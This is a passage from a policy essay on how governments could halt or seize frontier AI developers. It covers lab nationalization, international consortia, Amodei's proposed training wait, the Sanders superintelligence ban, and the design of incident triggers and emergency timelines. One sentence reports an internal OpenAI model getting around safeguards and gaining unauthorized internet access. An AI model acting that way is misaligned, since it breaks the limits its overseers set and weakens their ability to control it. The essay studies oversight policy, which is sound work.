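Even a lawful and fully funded seizure might fail because the staff leave. The fullest version of this objection comes from jhallard, in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, a writer who spent a few years on the technical side of a frontier developer. The essay assumes that the government can overcome every legal obstacle, and follows what happens next:

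1. The government obtains an existing model on its own terms. Within a quarter, competitors have something better.
2. It demands the newest model, which refuses some military tasks because of how the company trained it.
3. It compels the company to retrain the model. The work takes twice as long as usual, because people stop working late and start documenting everything to protect themselves.
4. Three or four senior researchers leave within a month. Their teams reorganize, investors lower the company's value, and the company struggles to pay for the computing power it has ordered.
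5. The government guarantees the company's debts in return for board seats and more classified work. It now controls a company that is no longer at the frontier.

The scenario is invented, but some facts support it. Under California law, companies generally can't stop researchers from joining a competitor, and many of the best are rich enough to quit. Meta hired top researchers with pay packages worth tens of millions of dollars and, when jhallard was writing in early 2026, had not caught up with the leading developers. The strongest evidence is from November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Altman, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and the board reinstated him within five days.

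Those employees had a standing job offer from Microsoft, and many also stood to lose money they expected from a planned share sale. If the state took over every leading developer, people who quit would have nowhere comparable to work in the United States, though they could go abroad or retire. The government could not use the DPA to make them stay. If it took over only one company, competitors could hire everyone who left, which may be the best practical argument for a single national project.

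Chips, data centers and weights are much easier for a government to keep than staff are. jhallard accepts that a government could give a developer's existing computing capacity to another laboratory within weeks, provided that laboratory could use it. How much the staff objection matters therefore depends on the purpose of the seizure. A government that wants to stop a dangerous project needs the machines and every copy of the weights. It does not need the researchers' goodwill, though some of them might repeat the work elsewhere. A government that wants to build the next model itself needs most of the researchers to keep working at full effort.

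Automation could weaken the objection. If a model does most of the research, more of the important knowledge is in its weights, and a state that seized them would need fewer people. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest some movement this way, though people still choose the research and judge its results. But faster progress would also make a seized model obsolete sooner. If the rest of the field moved twice as fast as jhallard assumed, the model would fall behind in about six weeks instead of three months.

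The US government owns nuclear weapons laboratories such as Los Alamos but contracts outside organizations to run them. Because the scientists aren't on federal pay scales, the laboratories can keep experts the civil service couldn't hire. Under a similar arrangement for an AI developer, the government would own the model weights and the secure site while the company continued to employ the researchers. This would not persuade researchers who objected to the work itself to stay, and those most likely to object are the safety specialists a worried government would most want to keep.

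### A project shared among countries

Proposals for an international project differ most over who would belong to it. In 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a *Multinational AGI Consortium*, which would be the only body allowed to develop the most advanced AI. Its members would ban such work everywhere else. The plan would require China's agreement and a way to check compliance. In 1946, the United States proposed a similar arrangement for atomic energy, in which an international authority would own the dangerous plants, but the Soviet Union refused.

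Other proposals use CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, as a model. Its founders set up a provisional council in 1952, its convention took effect in 1954, and its first accelerator started in 1957. The convention requires CERN to publish its results and stay out of military work. These rules suit particle physics, but a laboratory holding AI model weights that criminals could misuse would have to keep secrets.

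In a 2025 paper for Forethought, William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar favor Intelsat, the organization that built the first worldwide satellite telephone and television network, as a model for a joint AGI project. They argue that AGI would be mainly a commercial technology, as satellites were, and that Intelsat benefited both the United States and its allies more than an American network alone would have. Eleven countries signed an interim agreement in August 1964, 18 months after the American satellite company Comsat was founded. Votes depended on investment, so the United States began with about 61% of them. The first satellite was in orbit by April 1965, but the permanent agreement did not take effect until 1973.

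An interim agreement of this kind is probably the fastest way to start an international project. The president could sign one without the two-thirds Senate vote that a treaty requires, though Congress would still have to fund the project. Allies would have a reason to join, since the June export order just showed them how easily Washington could cut off their access. Several also have something to offer, such as Dutch control over the supply of chipmaking machines.

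A majority of the votes would also let the United States overrule its partners whenever it chose, and Britain or France might decide that a minority share in a US emergency project was not worth having. The Soviet Union never joined the original Intelsat, and in 1971 it founded a rival network with its allies. China already has leading AI developers and could likewise respond to a Western project by founding a rival one.

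## Laws, triggers and plans that could be written in advance

The US government would need a new statute to halt or take over an AI developer without the company's consent. Congress could write one in advance. By the end of 2026 it had several proposals to work from, including an outline from the head of a frontier developer and a bill that would stop advanced AI development.

### Amodei's speed limit

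In September 2026 Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that AI companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. On November 30 the Anthropic chief executive followed this with an outline for legislation, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). The law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, and it has five parts:

- Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would publicly disclose serious incidents.
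- Government agencies, or outside organizations they license, would test frontier models. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk to the public.
- Independent evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee, much as bank examiners work inside banks.
- A company that had built a significantly more capable model would have to wait before using it to improve future models. The wait would start at perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could lengthen it substantially.
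- The agency would block models that reached set levels of capability without matching gains in safety and security.

Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a two-part newsletter post on the plan, says the blocking power and the capability levels together come close to a license to train. Amodei wants officials to use them through a "well-defined administrative process" to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, supports the power but doubts that any process can avoid contested judgment calls, because the science of assessing these risks is still poor. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which produced the *AI 2027* scenario.

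A waiting period requires less judgment than a ban on self-improvement because it restricts a particular model for a fixed time, whatever research the company planned to do with it. A ban would have to draw a line somewhere between routine coding help and a model that builds its successor alone.

A wait delays development without stopping it, since the company can continue its research with its previous model. Lifland estimates that if a wait of 60 to 90 days applied to every improvement, however small, starting in January 2027, AI able to fully automate AI research would arrive about 2 months later, and AI able to do nearly all white-collar work 3.5 to 5 months later. These are medians of wide ranges. The delay to automated AI research is about as long as a single wait, probably because the new model goes unused while research continues with the old one. The delay to white-collar automation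 is longer, presumably because using a weaker model for research also slows the development of each later generation.

Anthropic has adopted a much shorter version. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research meant to make future models more capable, though safety and security staff may use it. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) links the difference to pressure from investors and competitors. Anthropic also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and used the time to move staff to security work. Lifland's model suggests the 14-day wait would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept it up throughout. The six-week postponement would delay dangerous capabilities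 by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, likens the 14-day wait to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 while driving through fog near the Grand Canyon. He assumes, optimistically, that six more generations of Claude would follow once self-improvement takes off. A 14-day wait for each would add at most 84 days in total.

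Lifland would rather cap the computing power that companies may use for AI research. Amodei considered such a cap in September but now prefers capability levels because, as Parekh explains, they reward a company for making its models safer. A cap is easier to check, because an inspector can count chips, whereas deciding whether a model has reached a capability level depends on tests that experts interpret differently.

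On the day Amodei's essay came out, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). OpenAI had delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around safeguards and gained unauthorized internet access. But Altman and Brockman gave the government no part in enforcing the limits, so a company could drop them under pressure.

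### A ban with six precursors

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 23, 2026. Their official summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar), defines superintelligence in two ways. One is a system that matches or exceeds human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that somebody could easily modify to do so. The other is a system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing the US government.

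The bill also bans systems that fall short of superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) explains that the bill defines a "precursor" as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, and lists six. Nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that shows even one. The first is the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Another concerns getting around restrictions to hack into computers.

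When they announced the bill, the sponsors said that today's models can already do both of these things. If so, the bill would outlaw current frontier models on the day it took effect, and company staff could be guilty just for possessing them. The criminal penalties, up to 20 years in prison, cover reckless violations as well as deliberate ones. A company that broke the law could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty."

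This means the list of precursors cannot work as a trigger, since a trigger has to be set above the present level. Supporters may not mind. Sanders wants to stop now, and told reporters that a driver racing toward a cliff should hit the brakes. But Congress could not hold this bill in reserve until models became dangerous, because by the bill's own terms they already are.

The bill would also immediately pause work on any model trained with 10^25 or more computing operations, the threshold the EU uses for systemic risk. The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. The staffing condition could make the pause very long. The Department of Homeland Security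 opened in March 2003, about three months after President Bush signed the law creating it, but it absorbed 22 existing agencies, and an AI department would have few to absorb. Opponents of AI in the Senate could also prolong the pause by refusing to confirm the department's leaders.

Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considered it unlikely to pass in the Republican Congress of the time. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, but Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, notes that any AI bill would still have to survive a veto from a president who wants light regulation. Casar now talks of a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement alone, which he thinks some Republicans might support. That bill would need to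 define recursive self-improvement, a term the larger bill uses only once and never defines.

### The employees' letter and the Manchester Compact

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 AI company employees signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. A government could back this work without deciding whether or when to slow down. The tools would presumably include ways for one country to check what a rival's chips are doing without seeing the rival's secrets. These would take years to design and test. If governments don't start until they want an agreement, they probably won't be able to verify one.

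Britain has started with principles. On November 30 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI could be near a tipping point at which it improves itself without human direction. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the Prime Minister's Office (2026) says Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI.

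The part on disclosure could matter most in an emergency, because governments without frontier developers on their soil learn of problems late. The timing is less promising, since G20 leaders usually meet near the end of the year and Benjamin Todd's extrapolation puts Anthropic close to fully automated research by the end of 2027. Business Quarter reported in December that Burnham had indicated international principles should come before a British AI bill. If ministers follow that order, they would enter 2028 with a statement of principles and the same 2004 emergency law they have now. They could avoid this by drafting the bill while they negotiate the compact.

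### How a trigger works

A trigger is a condition agreed in advance that sets off a specified action. Holden Karnofsky popularized one form, the "if-then commitment", in a 2024 essay for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank in Washington. If a model can do a certain dangerous thing, the developer must have certain protections in place, and must delay development or release until they are. In one of Karnofsky's examples, if a model can guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, the developer must make sure that users cannot easily get that help from it.

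The main attraction of threshold commitments is that nobody has to predict when the model will arrive. Mengesha and colleagues describe them as tripwires that replace forecasts. They add that developers publish substantially different thresholds, that there is no reliable way to confirm whether a company has crossed one, and that companies under commercial pressure usually abandon promises nobody enforces.

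A government writing its own trigger has to specify what to measure, who certifies the result, and what follows. For AI self-improvement, the measure might be the pace of research compared with an earlier period, as in Anthropic's policy. Certification is harder, because the developer has the data but also the strongest reason to report a number just under the threshold, while a political appointee could misuse the power against a disliked company. One workable arrangement is for the developer to hand over its raw figures, evaluators inside the company to calculate the result, and an agency to certify it by a fixed date. If they disagree when that date arrives, the law could treat the condition as met, but only for a mild and temporary response.

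The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small group that already tests models by agreement with the companies, is the natural certifier in the United States. According to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a blueprint that a frontier developer published in June proposed strengthening CAISI to measure recursive self-improvement, among other things. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, wants Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year and let it advise senior officials directly. LawAI, whose 2024 memorandum ranked the existing powers, argues that building the capacity to govern transformative AI will take years. A trigger can be written into law much faster, but it has no effect until someone can run the test.

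### How triggers misfire

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, built a set of triggers and tried it on real cases. Their framework decides whether an AI incident needs an international response. It has eight criteria, which an official works through in order:

1. Was AI a cause?
2. Does the incident fall under an existing exclusion, such as military use?
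3. Did a model help with a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, did somebody steal a model's weights, or did the developer lose control? Any of these escalates the case at once, whether or not anyone has come to harm.
4. Does it share a cause with earlier incidents, so that officials should judge them together?
5. What kind of harm has occurred, and does it reach the top two of five levels of severity?
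6. Does containing it require several countries?
7. Would permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. If it was a near miss, did it reveal a weakness that exists elsewhere?

Of the ten cases tested, five escalated, two produced a lesser alert, and three dropped out. One of the three was an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, which dropped out because nobody had confirmed that AI played a part. That confirmation could come too late in an emergency, so it is risky to apply the opening question strictly.

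The Hugging Face break-in would probably have escalated at the third step, as a loss of developer control, but California's reporting law might not have covered it. Gomez and colleagues attribute such gaps to rules that apply only after harm is confirmed. Under California's law, even the theft of a model's weights is reportable only once it has caused death, injury or property damage. The World Health Organization's rules avoid this problem by requiring countries to report a single case of smallpox.

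Rules that judge each incident alone also miss harm that builds up. In one of the cases, an image generator produced about 6,700 nonconsensual sexualized images an hour, and no single image would have scored as severe. Amodei's waiting period has the same weakness. It applies only to a model with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company could release a string of small improvements and never have to wait. Lifland's estimates assume that the rule covers every increment. The rule could come close to that if it compared each new model with the last one that completed a wait.

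Other triggers are impossible to test or leave wide gaps. The EU's AI Act uses "serious harm to a person's health" as a trigger without specifying how a developer would measure it. California defines a catastrophe measurably, as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in damage, but an incident with 40 deaths would fall below that threshold. The EU's rules for computer failures at financial firms are a better model because they combine several modest thresholds, such as 100,000 affected clients or more than 24 hours of disruption.

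Last, most rules are written for events with a beginning and an end. Gomez and colleagues worry about continuing harms, such as chatbots that worsen mental illness, for which an event-based trigger either never goes off or never stops. They recommend copying banks, which tolerate a normal level of fraud and escalate when losses rise above it. The same approach would suit self-improvement, which is also a continuing process. Officials would agree on a baseline rate, measure the rate every month, and act when it jumped, instead of arguing over the day self-improvement "began".

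Even a good test can give mostly false alarms when danger is rare. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 frontier model in 20 is dangerous, and that the test catches 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. Among 400 models, it would flag 18 of the 20 dangerous ones and 19 of the 380 safe ones, so more than half of its 37 alarms would be false. It would be a mistake for such an alarm to trigger a six-month shutdown, but reasonable for it to trigger a demand for data and a short wait. Any heavier measure could then depend on a second, stricter test.

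### What a draft has to settle

A government that keeps an emergency AI law ready would have to answer at least six questions in the text.

- What does it cover? A number of computing operations is easy to check but ages quickly, and a phrase such as "could lead to" covers nearly everything. A draft could use the number only to decide which companies must report, and use test results to decide which models the government may stop. It should cover models used only inside a company, which the EU's law largely omits.
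- Who decides? One official can act within hours, and may also act out of resentment, as a federal judge found in Anthropic's case. Separating the agency that certifies the facts from the person who signs the order costs perhaps a day.
- What may the government do? Separate clauses for information, access, a wait, a halt to training and a cutoff of computing power would let officials choose the mildest that works. If a court struck one down, the others would survive. The law should also make companies install and rehearse the means of shutting down, as Sobel's clause in Britain would have done.
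- How long does it last? An AI data center bill that Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate (2026) in March shows one extreme. Its moratorium would continue until Congress passed a broad AI law that "expressly terminates the moratorium", in words quoted by the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. Doing nothing would keep the ban in force forever. Under a 30-day limit with a vote to extend, doing nothing would end it.
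- Who pays? The government probably owes nothing for a halt of a few months, on the precedent of the gold mines it closed in 1942. A fixed payment for idle chips after, say, 90 days would still be worth considering, since a company that can predict its losses has less reason to fight the order. The sponsors' summary of the superintelligence bill does not mention compensation.
- What can a court do? The 2008 bank bill arrived with a clause barring all review, which lawmakers refused to accept. A draft could instead send every challenge to one court, with a hearing within a week and a ruling within three. The order would stay in force meanwhile, provided that officials had recorded in writing why they could not hear the company first.

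Congress would also need a bill to carry the draft text. It could use a renewal of the Defense Production Act, such as H.R. 7688, which is one of the few bills on industrial emergencies that Congress has to take up every few years, or it could use the annual defense bill. Until then, a committee could hold the draft and keep it open to criticism from companies and civil liberties lawyers. The secrecy of the May-Johnson drafting and the narrowness of Britain's influenza bill are both reasons to publish it.

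### Kupor's and Sacks's objections

Scott Kupor, a leader of the administration's Super Intelligence Force, argues that rigid legislation would immediately become obsolete. He told Curi (2026), in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, that the worst approach would be "to assume a static set of knowledge" and write rules based on it that have unintended consequences.

The history of AI rules gives him some support. President Biden's reporting threshold was ten times the EU's, though officials chose both within about a year. Amodei's proposals have changed too. In June he wanted mandatory testing and thought more aggressive rules might follow, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Within six months he was also asking for a waiting period on self-improvement.

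But without a new law, the government would have to rely in an emergency on statutes from 1934, 1950 and 1977 and an export law from 2018, none written with frontier models in mind. The June order against Anthropic is a fair example of the unintended consequences Kupor fears, since a rule about foreigners made two models unavailable to everyone. A law can also set the procedure and let an agency set the thresholds. The major questions doctrine makes vague grants of power vulnerable in court, so Congress would have to state plainly that the agency may halt training and let it adjust only the level at which it does so. A draft that Congress has not passed need not go stale in the way Kupor describes, because its drafters can revise it every few months without a vote.

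Kupor and other officials also think outside audits and direct reports to corporate boards may achieve much of what regulation would, since false statements to investors carry serious penalties under securities law. Those penalties give companies a strong reason to be honest, but a company that accurately told its shareholders about a dangerous training run would have met its duty to them and could continue the run.

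Axios reported in December that David Sacks, who advises the president from outside government, had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry writes the rules for its own benefit. Curi places Sacks among those who worry that a slowdown or new rules would reduce competition among frontier companies. Others share his suspicion. Scientific American noted that an earlier Anthropic call for a pause came days after the company had confidentially filed to sell shares. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that Amodei's proposals got a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

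The charge that the plan serves Anthropic's interests is partly fair. Evaluators and audits cost about the same for a small frontier company as for a large one, and Anthropic already pays for them, so a law requiring them would raise its rivals' costs more than its own. The rest of the plan is harder to explain by self-interest. The waiting period would mostly bind whoever has the best model and give the others time to catch up. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and says that obeying the new law should not protect a company from lawsuits (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). A company seeking protection through regulation would normally ask for the opposite on both points. Congress could easily test Anthropic's motives by writing a version in which the government pays for the evaluators and seeing whether the company still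 supports it.

The administration also insists that America must stay ahead. Amodei himself says the American lead over China is rarely more than six to twelve months. If the waiting period delays full automation of AI research by two months, it uses up between a sixth and a third of that lead. If it delays the automation of office work by five months, it could use up nearly all of a six-month lead. Lifland accepts this arithmetic but concludes that the United States should pause and try very hard to reach a deal with China, since he thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years in any case. Their main disagreement is over whether China would agree, which nobody has yet tested with a serious offer. A law could allow for both answers by letting the agency shorten the wait if it found that a foreign rival was about to overtake the United States.

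### A 90-day window

Suppose the window is 90 days. An unprepared government learns of the change through an ordinary incident report, starts its assessment from nothing, and then asks Congress for a law. A prepared government already has evaluators inside the company, a statute in force, and operators who have rehearsed. The usable time is what remains of the 90 days after reporting, assessment, authorization and enforcement, and these preparations could shorten each step.

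| Step | Unprepared (days) | Prepared (days) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report | 15 | 1 | California's deadline for reporting a critical safety incident; the 24-hour first notice in Britain's cyber bill |
| Assess | 30 | 14 | The longest testing period in the June executive order; the 14 days that some in the industry wanted |
| Authorize | 30 | 2 | About halfway between the 2008 bank rescue (18 days) and the PATRIOT Act (45); an assumption that an official need only sign |
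| Comply | 10 | 5 | Assumptions |
| Total | 85 | 22 | |
| Usable time | 5 | 68 | |

Having the law already in place accounts for 28 of the 63 days that preparation saves. Faster assessment saves 16, faster reporting 14, and faster compliance 5. If the government had a finished bill but no law, and Congress passed it in six days, as Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act, the prepared total would rise to 26 days, leaving 64. That assumes lawmakers agree and the president signs. McDaniel (2026), *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, found that members of Congress are more willing to regulate AI than before but may not act quickly.

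The time allowed for assessment is the figure most likely to be wrong. METR's assessment at Anthropic took 77 days, with the company's help. If a prepared government needed that long, it would take 85 days in total and have 5 left, the same as the unprepared government in the table, which assessed in 30 days and waited for Congress. The ready statute would then have saved no time, so evaluators who already know the company's systems are at least as valuable as the law.

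The same steps give very different results in shorter and longer windows:

| Window | Usable time, unprepared | Usable time, prepared |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | None (55 days too late) | 8 days |
| 90 days | 5 days | 68 days |
| 180 days | 95 days | 158 days |

In a 180-day window, even the unprepared government has about three months in which its measure can work, so preparation mainly gives the measure more time. In a 90-day window, preparation determines whether the measure does any good. In a 30-day window, an extra week of argument over the test results would leave the prepared government with one day in which its measure can work.

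A waiting period written into law would give officials time to work before a company could use its new model for further research. If a 60-day wait began on the day the company finished the model, a prepared government that needed 22 days would have 38 left before the model could help build its successor. An unprepared government that needed 85 days would be 25 days late. Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait would end the day before the prepared government finished its assessment.
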